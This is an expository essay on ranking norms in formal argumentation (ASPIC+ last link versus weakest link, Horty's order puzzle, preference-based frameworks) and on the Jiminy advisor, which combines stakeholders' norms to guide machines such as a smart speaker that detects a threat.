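The main argument for ranking norms is that people already do it. A constitution overrides a statute, and a statute overrides a town's by-laws. Many engineering codes put public safety above loyalty to an employer. In *Weakest link, prioritized default logic and principles in argumentation*, Pardo, Yu and colleagues (2025) name authority, recency and specificity as bases for such hierarchies, so that precedence goes to the norm from the higher body, the later norm or the more specific one. A designer who copies an existing order does not have to decide alone whether privacy matters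 more than obedience to the law, and the people affected can inspect the order before any conflict arises. One ranking of the smart home's eight norms also settles which norm takes precedence in each of the 28 pairs, including pairs nobody thought about.

### From ranked rules to ranked arguments

ASPIC+ compares arguments, and one argument can use several norms of different rank. Modgil and Prakken define two standard ways to derive preferences among arguments from priorities among rules. *Last link* compares the last defeasible rules of the two arguments. *Weakest link* compares all their defeasible rules and all their ordinary premises.

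An argument that ends in a defeasible step has exactly one last defeasible rule. If it ends in a strict step, its last defeasible rules are those of the arguments that feed into that step, so there may be several. Both methods therefore need a way to compare sets. Modgil and Prakken give two, which they call elitist and democratic. For non-empty sets of rules Γ and Γ′, where X < Y means that X ranks below Y:

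- *Elitist:* Γ is weaker than Γ′ if there is an X in Γ such that X < Y for every Y in Γ′.
- *Democratic:* Γ is weaker than Γ′ if for every X in Γ there is a Y in Γ′ such that X < Y.

If the ranking covers every pair of rules, the elitist method compares the lowest-ranked rule in each set, and the democratic method compares the highest. Under both, any non-empty set is weaker than the empty set, and the empty set is never weaker than any set. Both methods compare sets of ordinary premises the same way, with a ranking for premises. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* keeps the two rankings separate because they can measure different things, such as sensor reliability for premises and legal precedence for rules.

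Under last link, argument B is weaker than argument A if B's last defeasible rules form the weaker set. Only if neither argument has a defeasible rule do the ordinary premises count. Under weakest link there are three cases:

1. If neither argument has defeasible rules, compare their ordinary premises.
2. If neither has ordinary premises, compare all their defeasible rules.
3. Otherwise, B is weaker than A only if it is weaker on both counts.

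The third case can leave a conflict unresolved. Suppose one argument rests on a muffled recording and a high-ranking legal norm, while its opponent rests on a clear video and a lower-ranking norm from the parents. The first is weaker on premises and the second is weaker on rules, so neither is weaker overall and they defeat each other. Under last link, the argument from the legal norm would win.

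Modgil and Prakken prove that the last-link and weakest-link methods, with either way of comparing sets, meet the condition on rankings required for consistent conclusions in ASPIC+.

### The order puzzle

The choice of method can change what an agent ought to do, as a puzzle by the philosopher John Horty illustrates. Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, retell it. Corporal O'Reilly has three superiors. The Captain dislikes the cold, the Major wants to save energy, and the Colonel dislikes being too warm and doesn't care about energy. It is winter, and their standing orders are:

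| Rank | Officer | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Captain | winter ⇒ heating on |
| 2 | Major | winter ⇒ window closed |
| 3 (highest) | Colonel | heating on ⇒ window open |

In this example, "it is winter" is an axiom. One argument uses the Captain's order to conclude that the heating should be on. A longer argument adds the Colonel's order and concludes that the window should be open. A third uses the Major's order alone and concludes that the window should be closed. Nothing attacks the argument for the heating, so the corporal ought to turn it on under every version of ASPIC+ considered here. The two arguments about the window rebut each other, so the choice between them depends on the ranking.

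Under the last-link principle, the argument for opening the window wins because its last rule is the Colonel's (3), while the last rule for closing it is the Major's (2). The heating is therefore on and the window is open.

Under the weakest-link principle with the elitist ordering, the sets to compare are {1, 3} for opening the window and {2} for closing it. The argument for opening is weaker because its set contains a rule, the Captain's, that ranks below everything in the other set. The window therefore stays closed.

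Under the **democratic weakest-link** ordering, the argument for opening the window is weaker only if rules 1 and 3 both rank below rule 2, and rule 3 does not. The argument for closing it uses only rule 2, which ranks below rule 3. The argument for closing is weaker, so the outcome is again to open the window.

The democratic version of weakest link agrees with last link here, but only because it ranks an argument by its highest rule, wherever in the chain that rule occurs. Suppose instead that the Colonel orders the heating on, the Captain orders the window open whenever the heating is on, and the Major still wants it closed. The sets are again {1, 3} and {2}, so democratic weakest link favours opening the window, although the only officer who wants it open is the lowest in rank. Last link and elitist weakest link both favour keeping it closed. The democratic version therefore looks hard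 to defend for ranked orders, and Pardo and colleagues note that the debate between last link and weakest link centres on the elitist version.

Liao, Oren and colleagues set aside the reading in which the Colonel's order also implies that the heating should be off if the window is closed, because their procedures use only the norms as given. ASPIC+ does not allow the inference either, since a defeasible rule cannot be applied in reverse.

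### Three procedures for following ranked orders

Logicians had designed procedures that derive a list of duties directly from ranked norms and facts, without argumentation. Liao and colleagues compare three of these procedures with ASPIC-style argumentation.

*Greedy* repeatedly applies the highest-ranking norm whose condition holds, unless the result would contradict something already established. The Colonel's condition does not hold at first, because the heating is not yet on. Greedy therefore applies the Major's order, which closes the window, and then the Captain's, which turns on the heating. The Colonel's condition now holds, but Greedy cannot apply his order because it would contradict the Major's.

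*Reduction* starts with a guess at the final result. It takes every norm whose condition holds under that guess, deletes the conditions, and runs Greedy on the resulting norms. It accepts the guess if Greedy returns it. If the guess is "heating on, window open", all three orders become unconditional and the Colonel's order beats the Major's, so Greedy returns the guess. The guess "heating on, window closed" produces the same three unconditional orders, so Greedy again returns "heating on, window open" and the guess fails.

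*Optimization* first selects norms that the agent can obey together. It goes through them from highest to lowest and keeps each one it can add without a contradiction. It keeps the Colonel's order, then the Major's, since the two conflict only if the heating is on. Adding the Captain's order would turn on the heating and create a contradiction, so Optimization drops it. The only remaining duty is to keep the window closed.

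| Procedure | What the corporal ought to do | Order he breaks | Matching argumentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | heating on, window closed | Colonel's | weakest link, ignoring shared norms |
| Reduction | heating on, window open | Major's | last link |
| Optimization | window closed, no duty to heat | Captain's | weakest link with extra defeats |

The third column suggests that a ranking has no obvious meaning. Greedy always selects the highest-ranked applicable norm, yet it leads the corporal to break the highest-ranked order. Only Optimization has the corporal disobey just the lowest officer, and neither last link nor weakest link gives that result by itself.

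The last column reports three theorems. They hold if the ranking is total, meaning that it compares every pair of norms and contains no ties. Each norm has a single condition, all norms are defeasible duties, and the semantics is stable. Under these assumptions, Liao and colleagues prove that:

- the result of Greedy is the set of conclusions of the only stable extension under weakest link;
- the results of Reduction are the sets of conclusions of the stable extensions under last link;
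- the result of Optimization is the set of conclusions of the only stable extension under weakest link, once the program has added certain defeats.

The first theorem needs a modified weakest link that ignores norms common to both arguments. Suppose the Major's order, like the Colonel's, applies only when the heating is on. Both arguments about the window then begin with the Captain's order. Under ordinary weakest link, both are as weak as that order, so they defeat each other even though the disagreement is between a Major and a Colonel. Ignoring the shared order leaves the Colonel's 3 against the Major's 2, so the window opens, as it does under Greedy.

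The defeats added in the third theorem target the lowest norm involved in a conflict. When one argument defeats another under weakest link, it now also defeats every part of the defeated argument that contains that argument's lowest norm. In the original puzzle, the Major's argument therefore defeats the argument for the heating, which it does not contradict. In the modified puzzle, both sides use the lowest norm, so the program adds an auxiliary argument to defeat them both, and the heating stays off. Looking ahead in this way can be attractive in a moral machine, which would avoid making a promise if keeping it would break a more important duty. But the machine would also leave a minor duty undone even though no norm forbids the act that duty requires.

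Another drawback of last link is that it can produce several results, or none, even when the ranking has no ties. Liao and colleagues give an abstract example, which the barracks can illustrate. From lowest to highest, the orders are: heat in winter; do not heat in winter; if the heating is on, post a guard at the boiler; if there is a guard at the boiler, keep the heating on. If the corporal leaves the heating off, the last two orders never apply, and he has followed the higher of the first two. If he turns it on, the third order requires a guard, and the fourth then provides a new argument for heating whose last rule is the highest of all. Both outcomes are stable. In the second, the lowest order starts a loop that leads back to heating, now supported by the highest order. Weakest link rules this out because the longer argument still contains the lowest order.

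### Officers of equal rank

Real hierarchies contain ties, and the theorems do not survive them. Suppose two captains and two majors give these orders:

- First captain: turn on the heating.
- Second captain: open the window.
- First major: if the heating is on, close the window.
- Second major: if the window is open, turn off the heating.

Greedy picks one captain's order, and a major's order then takes precedence over the other captain's. The result is either heating with the window closed or an open window without heating. Weakest link allows a third outcome, with the heating on and the window open, which follows both captains' orders and violates both majors'. Each major's order depends on a captain's order, so under weakest link an argument that uses a major's order is no stronger than a captain's order. Last link excludes the third outcome because it compares a major's order directly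 with a captain's.

Pardo and colleagues examine how far argumentation can match Greedy when there are ties, using Gerhard Brewka's prioritized default logic, which selects one strongest applicable rule at a time. They prove that every outcome of this logic is also a stable outcome under ordinary weakest link. An argumentation program that uses ordinary weakest link therefore finds every right answer, but it may add wrong ones. The version that ignores shared rules, which is exact without ties, can also miss right answers when there are ties.

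In ASPIC+, whether one argument defeats another depends only on the rules in those two arguments. Pardo and colleagues also prove that no method with this property can reproduce Brewka's logic exactly, as long as defeats arise only from contradictory conclusions or undercuts.

The example of the four officers proves this. Without the second major, Greedy may open the window first and then turn on the heating, so "heating on, window open" is a correct outcome. For this outcome to be stable, the second captain's argument for an open window must defeat the argument for closing it. With the second major present but not the first, the same reasoning shows that the first captain's argument for heating must defeat the argument against it. If defeat depends only on the two arguments concerned, both defeats remain when all four officers are present. "Heating on, window open" is then stable, although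 Greedy rejects it.

Pardo and colleagues leave open whether the problem is in Brewka's logic or in the requirement that defeat between two arguments depend only on those arguments. The requirement helps designers because adding an unrelated norm never changes which of two existing arguments defeats the other. Dropping it would make the system harder to check.

### Which link for duties, which for beliefs

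Two examples with the same structure suggest that duties and beliefs need different treatment. In the first, from *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, a professor snores in the university library. Snoring counts as misbehaviour, and the library may deny access to people who misbehave, but it may not deny access to professors. The rule that allows the library to deny access for misbehaviour ranks highest, the rule that protects professors comes next, and the rule that snoring is misbehaviour ranks lowest. The evidence that he snores is also weaker than the evidence that he is a professor. The library may deny him access under last link but not under weakest link.

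In the second example, a man was born in Scotland, so he is presumably Scottish and therefore presumably likes whisky. He also loves fitness, so he presumably doesn't like it. With the same ranking, last link gives the conclusion that he likes whisky, and weakest link gives the conclusion that he doesn't.

The usual view is that last link gives the right result in the professor example and weakest link in the whisky example. In the library, the conflict is between two rules about access. The snoring rule only establishes that the first of them applies, and its low rank should not matter after that. In the whisky example, every step is a guess about the same man, so the conclusion that he likes whisky because he is Scottish is at least as doubtful as the guess that he is Scottish.

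For beliefs, weakest link may even overstate the strength of a conclusion. Pardo and colleagues trace the idea to the philosopher Thomas Reid, who wrote in 1786 that the evidence for a conclusion can be no greater than that of the weakest link in the chain. Reid set only an upper limit, but John Pollock made it an exact measure in 1995 by setting a conclusion's strength equal to that of its weakest link. *Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation* (2021) separates the two ideas and finds only the limit generally desirable, because most methods of assigning strength do not satisfy the exact version. Arithmetic supports the limit, since two independent steps that are each right 80 per cent of the time are both right only 64 per cent of the time.

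The order puzzle gives another reason to prefer last link for duties. Under elitist weakest link, the corporal ought to turn on the heating and keep the window closed. Once he turns it on, "the heating is on" becomes a fact, so the argument for opening the window no longer depends on the Captain's order. It now contains only the Colonel's order, which outranks the Major's. Carrying out the first half of his instructions therefore reverses the second half, and he now ought to open the window. Under last link, he ought to open the window both before and after he turns on the heating.

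Dung proposed a general principle, called credulous cumulativity, that excludes such reversals. It requires that if a program accepts a conclusion and then treats it as a fact, the rest of what it accepted should remain acceptable. Both forms of weakest link violate this principle. Pardo and colleagues report that Modgil and Prakken, among others, reject it on the ground that a conclusion that has become certain may rightly defeat more than it could before. Their reasoning is convincing for beliefs, since a birth certificate proving that the man is Scottish should strengthen the case that he likes whisky. It is less convincing for an agent that plans ahead, because obeying an order is not new evidence about what the officers want.

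Some systems don't have to choose between the last link and the weakest link. If a program has no definitions and never derives one duty from another, every argument for a duty contains a single norm, which is both. But the corporal still reverses himself, because the Colonel's order cannot apply until the heating is actually on.

Pardo and colleagues also give an example in which last link produces a very bad result for a duty. A zombie has slapped Rob, which weakly supports the claim that he is infected, perhaps with a probability of 10 per cent. One norm requires locking up the infected, a much higher-ranked one requires killing them, and one ranked between these forbids killing Rob. Nothing attacks the claim that he is infected, so the program accepts it. Under last link, the program then compares only the two norms about killing, and it kills Rob. Under weakest link, the doubt about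 his infection also weakens the argument for killing him, so the program locks him up instead.

A defender of last link could answer that a program should not accept a claim with a probability of 10 per cent in the first place, but no single threshold suits every act, because graver acts require stronger evidence. A 10 per cent risk of infection may well justify locking Rob up. Weakest link gets this case right, but only by putting a probability and a moral rank on one scale, where 10 per cent counts as 1 and the norm against killing as 2. Nothing in the example determines how the two should compare. If the designer had given the infection rule a 3, a program using weakest link would kill Rob too.

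### Arguing about the ranking

A fixed ranking treats every situation alike, whichever link the designer chooses. In the secret cigarette case, the home assistant kept quiet because the smoker's privacy outweighed the partner's autonomy. If the secret were a contagious disease, the partner would have a much better claim to know, but a ranking with privacy on top would still keep the assistant silent. The designer can add an exception for diseases, and others for debts and threats, but she has to think of each case beforehand.

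*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposes a design for artificial moral agents that uses a fixed ranking of rules, taken from Horty's work. A rule loses if a higher-ranking active rule contradicts it. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) contrasts fixed-ranking theories with another kind that Horty developed, in which reasons themselves determine the priorities, so the order can vary with the context. Legal practice also suggests that rankings are open to argument. When an older, specific rule conflicts with a later, general one, lawyers have to argue about whether the more specific or the more recent rule should prevail.

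Sanjay Modgil extended Dung's frameworks to represent arguments of this kind. Modgil and Luck, in *Argumentation based Resolution of Conflicts Between Desires and Normative Goals*, explain the extension with a dispute about the weather in Hawaii:

- A: The BBC forecasts cool weather.
- B: CNN forecasts hot weather.
- C: The BBC is more trustworthy than CNN.
- D: Statistics show that CNN is more accurate than the BBC.
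- E: Statistics are a better basis for comparison than instincts about trustworthiness.

A and B attack each other. C is a reason to prefer A but contradicts neither forecast, so it attacks *B's attack on A*. If the dispute ended there, A would defeat B, B would not defeat A, and the only preferred extension would be {A, C}. D is a reason to prefer B, so it attacks A's attack on B. Since C and D express opposite preferences, they also attack each other, and the dispute is tied again. E then attacks C's attack on D, so D defeats C and B defeats A. The only preferred extension is {B, D, E}, and the two speakers should expect hot weather.

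An extended framework has a set of arguments, a relation R of attacks between arguments, and a relation D of attacks by arguments on the attacks in R. If arguments A and B attack each other, any argument that attacks A's attack on B and any argument that attacks B's attack on A must also attack each other. A *defeats* B relative to a set S of accepted arguments if A attacks B and no argument in S attacks that attack. In ASPIC+, the ranking is fixed before the program works out which arguments to accept. In an extended framework, the program works out the ranking and the acceptable arguments together.

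Defence therefore needs a stricter definition. When all five arguments are included, D attacks C, and C attacks D in return. In Dung's theory, this counterattack would be enough for {A, C} to defend C. But E cancels it, and nothing in {A, C} defeats E. Under Modgil's definition, a defence therefore succeeds only if the set can also defeat every argument that would cancel it, and can protect those further defeats in the same way.

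The case of the contagious disease has the same form. Let A be the argument for keeping the secret and B the argument for telling the partner. C is the household's general ranking, which puts privacy first. D is the claim that someone at risk of infection has a stronger interest in knowing, and E is the principle that a specific consideration overrides a general ranking. D and E together override C, so the assistant should tell the partner. If the secret is about a cigarette, the facts do not support D, so the same general ranking prevails and the assistant keeps quiet.

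Modgil and Luck apply the extended frameworks to agents whose own goals conflict with the norms of an organisation. An agent attending a conference in Hawaii wants to stay on Waikiki beach, while a norm requires a cheap hotel. An enforcing agent can threaten to withhold its funding for a later meeting in Leipzig, and the two can then argue about whether that loss outweighs the benefit of staying on the beach. Modgil and Luck do not want the norm to override the agent's goal automatically, because the norm may depend on a false belief about the situation, and designers cannot foresee every case in which breaking it would serve the organisation better. The agents must settle factual questions, including the weather, before they argue about goals, so that their wishes do not influence the answers.

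A one-way attack can also fail and leave both arguments acceptable. Suppose one argument recommends an action and another objects that it is too expensive. If the agent accepts a third argument, that the benefit matters more than the cost, it can perform the action and still accept that the action is expensive. Under the revised definition of conflict-free sets in ASPIC+, the agent could not accept both arguments, since one attacks the other.

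An assistant that can argue about priorities still needs some priorities that nobody disputes. If the household also held that a general ranking should override specific considerations, this principle would cancel D's attack on C just as E cancels C's attack on D, and the assistant would again have two preferred extensions. A further argument could break the tie, but it could be countered in the same way. The designer must eventually either supply a principle and allow no argument against it, or leave some conflicts unresolved.

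## Pooling the norms of several stakeholders: the Jiminy advisor

Someone has to rank the norms, and the people whose norms rank lowest may see no reason to accept the ranking. In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao and colleagues therefore assume no overall order of stakeholders, purposes or values. They compare a machine's stakeholders to sovereign states. No state outranks another under international law, but courts still have to settle disputes over contracts and inheritances that cross borders. The first version of their design, in their 2019 paper on the marijuana case, assumed an order of values and used it to choose between the two extensions.

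Putting one stakeholder in charge would be simpler, but every candidate has drawbacks. A smart speaker that enforced only the law might report every offence its owner commits, and Liao and colleagues ask who would buy it. A manufacturer has its own liability and image to protect. Users have inconsistent preferences. As pedestrians, they prefer that a self-driving car hit a wall and kill its one passenger rather than kill several people in the street, but they would rather not buy a car that does this. Liao and colleagues also reject majority rule, because any two of three stakeholders could overrule the third every time, whatever its reasons.

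Their alternative is to let the stakeholders' norms interact first, and to rank the stakeholders only if a conflict remains. They call the component that does this a Jiminy, after the cricket that acts as Pinocchio's conscience. The stakeholders can't be consulted every time a machine has to decide, so each supplies its norms in advance. These norms make up the stakeholder's *avatar*, and the avatars together form a "moral council". All avatars share facts, vocabulary and a list of incompatible statements, but each stakeholder answers for its own norms. The norms are public, so the other stakeholders can criticise them.

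A Jiminy first checks whether the facts meet the condition of any duty or definition. If they do not, the machine continues with its ordinary program. If they do, and every stakeholder's norms favour the same available action, the Jiminy recommends that action. Suppose a system that runs a hospital detects ordinary smoke and can either sound the fire alarm or alert the nurses' station. If all the norms favour the alarm, the Jiminy recommends it without any argumentation. If the norms do not all favour the same action, the Jiminy can work through four levels, looking for moral dilemmas at each.

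### The smart speaker

Liao and colleagues' main example is a smart speaker that listens in on a household and stores recordings. The recordings contain signs of a danger that could cost many lives. The stakeholders are the law, the users and the manufacturer. They share four facts: the manufacturer made the speaker, the speaker collects user data, the data point to a threat, and the manufacturer is a registered company in Norway. The stakeholders' norms and these facts yield six arguments:

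| Argument | Whose norms | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Law | the manufacturer made the speaker ⇒ comply with the law |
| A2 | Users | the speaker collects user data ⇒ protect the users' privacy |
| A3 | Users | the data point to a threat ⇒ report the threat |
| A4 | Manufacturer | the manufacturer is registered in Norway ⇒ it does business in Norway |
| A5 | Manufacturer | the data point to a threat ⇒ collect data without permission |
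| A6 | Manufacturer and law | A4, then: it does business in Norway ⇒ comply with the GDPR |

A4 applies a definition, and the other five arguments conclude duties. The GDPR is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation.

The shared list of incompatible statements determines the attacks:

- Protecting privacy and complying with the law exclude each other, so A1 and A2 attack each other.
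- Collecting data without permission and protecting privacy exclude each other, so A2 and A5 attack each other.
- Collecting data without permission and complying with the GDPR exclude each other, so A5 and A6 attack each other.
- Protecting privacy counts against reporting the threat, but not the other way round, so A2 attacks A3.
- Collecting data without permission counts against complying with the law, but not the other way round, so A5 attacks A1.

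Duties are equally strong until someone ranks the stakeholders, so each of these attacks initially counts as a defeat. Liao and colleagues use preferred semantics throughout the example.

### Separate arguments, pooled arguments, pooled norms

At the first level, the Jiminy evaluates each stakeholder's arguments separately. The law has only A1. Its GDPR norm does not apply because none of the law's own norms establishes that the manufacturer does business in Norway. The users have A2 and A3, and A2 defeats A3, so their privacy norm cancels their norm on reporting threats. The manufacturer has A4 and A5. Each stakeholder is left with one duty: to comply with the law, to protect privacy, or to collect data without permission. Any two of these duties are incompatible, so there are three dilemmas.

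At the second level, the Jiminy puts all the arguments into one framework. One stakeholder's objection can now remove another's argument. If one stakeholder's norms require reporting blasphemy, for example, another may object that the speakers are children, that the remark was not blasphemous, or that the country has no duty to report blasphemy.

In the speaker's case, the combined framework has two preferred extensions. One contains A3, A4 and A5, so the speaker ought to report the threat and collect data without permission. The other contains A2 and A4, so the speaker ought to protect privacy. Two dilemmas remain, one between protecting privacy and reporting the threat, and the other between protecting privacy and collecting data.

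A1 is in neither extension. A set containing A1 would need an argument that defeats A5, but only A2 does so, and A2 conflicts with A1. The dilemmas about obeying the law have therefore disappeared only because the speaker no longer has a duty to obey it. This result depends on a single entry in the shared list of incompatible statements. If complying with the law also counted against collecting data without permission, A1 would defeat A5 in return, and {A1, A3, A4} would be a third preferred extension. Whoever writes that list therefore influences the outcome, even though no stakeholder answers for it.

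The paper's list of defeats at this level leaves out A2's defeat of A5, but its text treats that conflict as mutual, as do Pardo and colleagues in their summary of the example. The reported result also requires this defeat, because without it nothing would defeat A5, and {A3, A4, A5} would be the only preferred extension.

At the third level, the Jiminy pools the norms themselves, so one argument can combine norms from different stakeholders. The manufacturer's definition now supplies the fact that the GDPR norm was missing, which makes A6 possible. A5 and A6 defeat each other, so A1 at last has an ally against A5. There are three preferred extensions:

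- {A1, A3, A4, A6}: comply with the law, report the threat and comply with the GDPR;
- {A3, A4, A5}: report the threat and collect data without permission;
- {A2, A4, A6}: protect privacy and comply with the GDPR.

Pooling the norms makes matters worse, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge, raising the number of dilemmas from two to five. Both dilemmas from the second level persist, two from the first level return, and a new one arises between complying with the GDPR and collecting data without permission. The new dilemma is at least informative, because it shows that the manufacturer's policy conflicted with data protection law all along. No single stakeholder had all the norms needed to reveal this conflict.

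Moving from the second level to the third can only add arguments and defeats, and an addition can either break a tie or create one. Liao and colleagues leave to future work the conditions under which a given level resolves every dilemma.

### A permission that settles the matter

They also give a variant in which the third level succeeds, replacing the GDPR norm with a legal permission under which a company doing business in Norway need not protect its users' privacy. The law cannot apply this norm by itself either, so nothing changes at the first two levels. At the third, the manufacturer's definition triggers the permission. The resulting argument defeats A2, and no duty can defeat it in return because permissions outrank duties. Liao and colleagues report a single preferred extension, in which the speaker ought to comply with the law and report the threat, even though neither the law nor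 the manufacturer could have settled the conflict with its own norms.

The reported duties follow only if the permission also defeats A5. Liao and colleagues state that it does, but nothing in their list of incompatible statements explains why. Permission not to protect privacy does not conflict with a duty to collect data. Without that defeat, there is still only one preferred extension and no dilemma, but the extension contains A5 instead of A1. The speaker then ought to report the threat and collect data without permission, and it has no duty to comply with the law.

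### Ranking the stakeholders

If a dilemma survives the third level, the Jiminy turns to norms of its own, which rank stakeholders under stated conditions. The speaker's Jiminy has three:

- If the device collects data, the law outranks the manufacturer.
- If the data point to a threat, the law outranks the users.
- If there is no threat, the users outrank the law.

The Jiminy can chain these rankings, and it uses them to compare arguments of the same kind, such as two arguments for duties. Let S(A) be the set of stakeholders whose norms argument A uses. A is stronger than B if

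- S(A) contains at least one stakeholder that S(B) does not, and
- every stakeholder found only in S(A) outranks every stakeholder found only in S(B).

The speaker collects data and the data point to a threat, so the first two ranking norms apply. A1 becomes stronger than A2 and A5, and A6 becomes stronger than A5, so A2 and A5 no longer defeat A1, and A5 no longer defeats A6. Because A5 attacks the stronger A1, A1 defeats A5 under the rule of reverse defeat. Nothing defeats A1 or A6, so the Jiminy accepts both and rejects A2 and A5. It also accepts A3, because A2 is rejected. The speaker ought to comply with the law, report the threat and comply with the GDPR, and no dilemma remains.

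The duty to report comes from the users, because the law in this example has no norm about threats. Ranking the law above the users removes their privacy norm, which had cancelled their own norm on reporting.

When the facts include the absence of a threat, the third ranking norm applies instead of the second. A3 and A5 do not arise, and A2 defeats A1. The speaker then ought to protect privacy and comply with the GDPR. A fixed ranking of stakeholders could not give the law priority in one case and the users priority in the other.

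### Sets that survive their own ranking

Stakeholders may dispute the facts on which a ranking depends, such as whether a situation is life-threatening. This creates a circle. The ranking depends on which arguments the Jiminy accepts, and which arguments it accepts depends on the ranking. Liao and colleagues adapt a two-stage test that Gerhard Brewka proposed in 1994:

1. Take a conflict-free set of arguments, including arguments for rankings, and read off the ranking that it contains.
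2. Recalculate the defeats under that ranking. Accept the set only if it is an extension under the new defeats.

In the speaker's case, the Jiminy adds the two ranking arguments to each of the three extensions from the third level. The three resulting sets contain the same ranking, so they lead to the same revised defeats. Under these defeats, only {A1, A3, A4, A6} with the two ranking arguments is a preferred extension. The other two sets fail because the ranking they contain causes one of their own members to be defeated.

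Brewka also required the set to be an extension under the original defeats. Liao and colleagues drop this requirement and show why by deleting the GDPR norm from the example. Without A6, the third level has the same two preferred extensions as the second, and neither contains A1. The ranking then favours A1, A3 and A4, a combination that was not an extension before. Under Brewka's requirement, the Jiminy would have no answer.

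With the two-stage test alone, a stakeholder could win by using its own argument to establish the ranking that favours it. Suppose a smart speaker detects shouting. The manufacturer's norms define shouting as an emergency, the users' norms define it as part of a game, and a ranking norm puts the manufacturer above the users in an emergency. Suppose also that "this is a game" counts against "this is an emergency", but not the other way round. Before any ranking, the users' argument defeats the manufacturer's. Now consider a set containing the manufacturer's argument and the ranking that follows from it. Under that ranking, the manufacturer's argument is stronger than the users' and defeats it, so the set passes the test.

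Liao and colleagues prevent this by also requiring that the facts, definitions and rankings in a set already form an extension by themselves, before any ranking takes effect. In the shouting example, the users' argument wins at that point, so the ranking never applies. A stakeholder cannot use a duty to gain rank either, since only facts and definitions can meet the conditions of ranking norms. The Jiminy can determine the ranking first and then work out the duties, and Liao and colleagues prove that it misses no acceptable set this way.

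The protection is weaker if the two definitions exclude each other. Neither definition then wins before the ranking is applied, so there are two preferred extensions, and the one in which the manufacturer outranks the users passes both tests. The manufacturer cannot simply impose its definition, but any dilemma between the two extensions remains unresolved. Two ranking norms that contradict each other can have the same effect. For such cases, Liao and colleagues suggest either leaving the machine's actions unconstrained or passing on the duties from a largest possible dilemma-free group of extensions. They do not claim to know which group to choose.

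### Who writes the ranking norms

The Jiminy ranks stakeholders only as a last resort, but in the original speaker example only the ranking produces an answer. The next table shows how the duties in the threat case depend on the ranking. Its first row is the published result, and the other rows apply the same definitions to different rankings.

| Ranking | What the speaker ought to do |
|---|---|
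| Law above users and manufacturer | comply with the law, report the threat, comply with the GDPR |
| Users above law, law above manufacturer | protect privacy, comply with the GDPR |
| Manufacturer above law, law above users | comply with the law, report the threat, comply with the GDPR |
| No ranking | either the duties in the first row or those in the second |

Whether the speaker reports its users depends on one norm, which determines whether the law or the users come first when there is a threat, so whoever writes that norm makes the moral choice. Liao and colleagues take the ranking norms as given and say only that the source of these norms depends on the domain. As they note, their comparison with international law fails here, because each country has its own rules for cross-border cases, whereas a Jiminy has a single set of ranking norms for everybody.

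Two of the Jiminy's designers, Marija Slavkovik and Leendert van der Torre, would probably not choose the ranking in the example. Both contributed to *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which returns to the smart speaker and the house that detects marijuana. The group considers the device's duty unclear in both cases and calls on regulators to take an informed position, but they personally think the home deserves a very high degree of privacy. A ranking norm based on this view would put the users first, so the speaker would not report the threat.

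In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao and colleagues want a system in which stakeholders can state their recommendations and discuss them in different contexts. They do not aim to solve the speaker's dilemma. They also regard the ranking norms as a safeguard, since a ranking can limit the damage if a stakeholder writes biased norms. Conditional norms are also easier to criticise than one overall order, because a reader can object to putting the law first when there is a threat without objecting to the rest. But a designer still needs a way to handle disagreement among the stakeholders about the ranking norm itself.

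The third row of the table is odd because the manufacturer outranks everybody, yet its norm on collecting data loses. The definition of strength seems to be the reason. Read literally, it makes A6 stronger than A5 under any ranking. A6 uses norms from the manufacturer and the law, while A5 uses norms from the manufacturer alone. A5 has no stakeholder that A6 lacks, so the law has nobody to outrank, and the second condition holds trivially. The fourth level would therefore discard the extension that contains A5 even without any ranking norms.

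On this reading, an argument always loses to a conflicting argument of the same kind that uses all of its sources and one more, even if the additional source ranks last. One could defend this by saying that the second argument has broader support, but in A6 the manufacturer contributes only the definition by which it does business in Norway, which hardly endorses the GDPR. Requiring each argument to have a stakeholder that the other lacks would remove the automatic advantage. The published result would stay the same, because A1 also defeats A5, but if the manufacturer ranked first, the speaker would face a dilemma between complying with the GDPR and collecting data.

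### When to stop, and what nobody foresaw

A designer also has to decide how far up the levels the Jiminy should go. Liao and colleagues expect higher levels to give better recommendations in general. For self-driving cars and other time-critical machines, they suggest starting at the first level and improving the recommendation until a deadline. In sensitive applications, the stakeholders may prefer to stop at the lowest level at which no dilemma remains. The Jiminy then ranks them, or combines one stakeholder's norms with another's definitions, only when necessary.

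Stopping early can change the recommendation, because a level without a dilemma may lack the argument that would create one. At the second level, with the defeats as the paper prints them, without A2's defeat of A5, there is one extension and no dilemma. A speaker that stops there will collect data without permission. The GDPR argument against doing so appears one level up.

The quick test can miss unforeseen moral problems because it recognises a situation as morally sensitive only if the situation meets the condition of some norm. If nobody has written a relevant norm, the machine follows its ordinary program, as it would in a morally neutral situation. Liao and colleagues accept this limitation. They point out that people sometimes discover only afterwards that they have acted immorally, and that legislators amend the law when new dangers appear. Stakeholders can amend their norms in the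 same way.

The comparison with people makes the machine look somewhat better than it is, because a person can sense that something is wrong without having a rule for it and can stop to ask. A mass-produced speaker that lacks a norm can also make the same mistake in every home until its norms are amended.

### Governor or advisor

The Jiminy's influence also depends on the machine it is part of. In a machine with no moral reasoning of its own, it serves as a *governor*. The machine's planner submits the possible actions, and the Jiminy rules out those that the argumentation does not support. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, designed to constrain the use of lethal force, is also an external filter on actions, but it relies on one stakeholder's assessment.

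If the machine has its own moral reasoner, the Jiminy serves as an *advisor*. Liao and colleagues describe two arrangements. In one, the machine delegates certain kinds of decision to the Jiminy, which acts as a governor for them. In the other, the machine's reasoner joins the council as another stakeholder. Liao and colleagues don't specify how a reasoner would express its views as norms, which depends on its abilities. The ranking norms would also have to specify when the machine's moral views outrank those of its users or the law.

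Liao and colleagues consider giving users a switch that turns the Jiminy off in either role. The machine would then act without any of the stakeholders' constraints. In practice, a user with this switch outranks the law regardless of the ranking norms, and in the speaker example that user may be the person planning the attack.

The manufacturer has a more lasting advantage because, as Slavkovik and colleagues point out, it can monitor and modify both the device's behaviour and its internal operation. Users can observe the behaviour and perhaps adjust it, but they have no access to the internal operation. The manufacturer therefore controls the device that holds every stakeholder's norms and the ranking between them. Publishing the norms does little good unless somebody can check that the device uses the published version.

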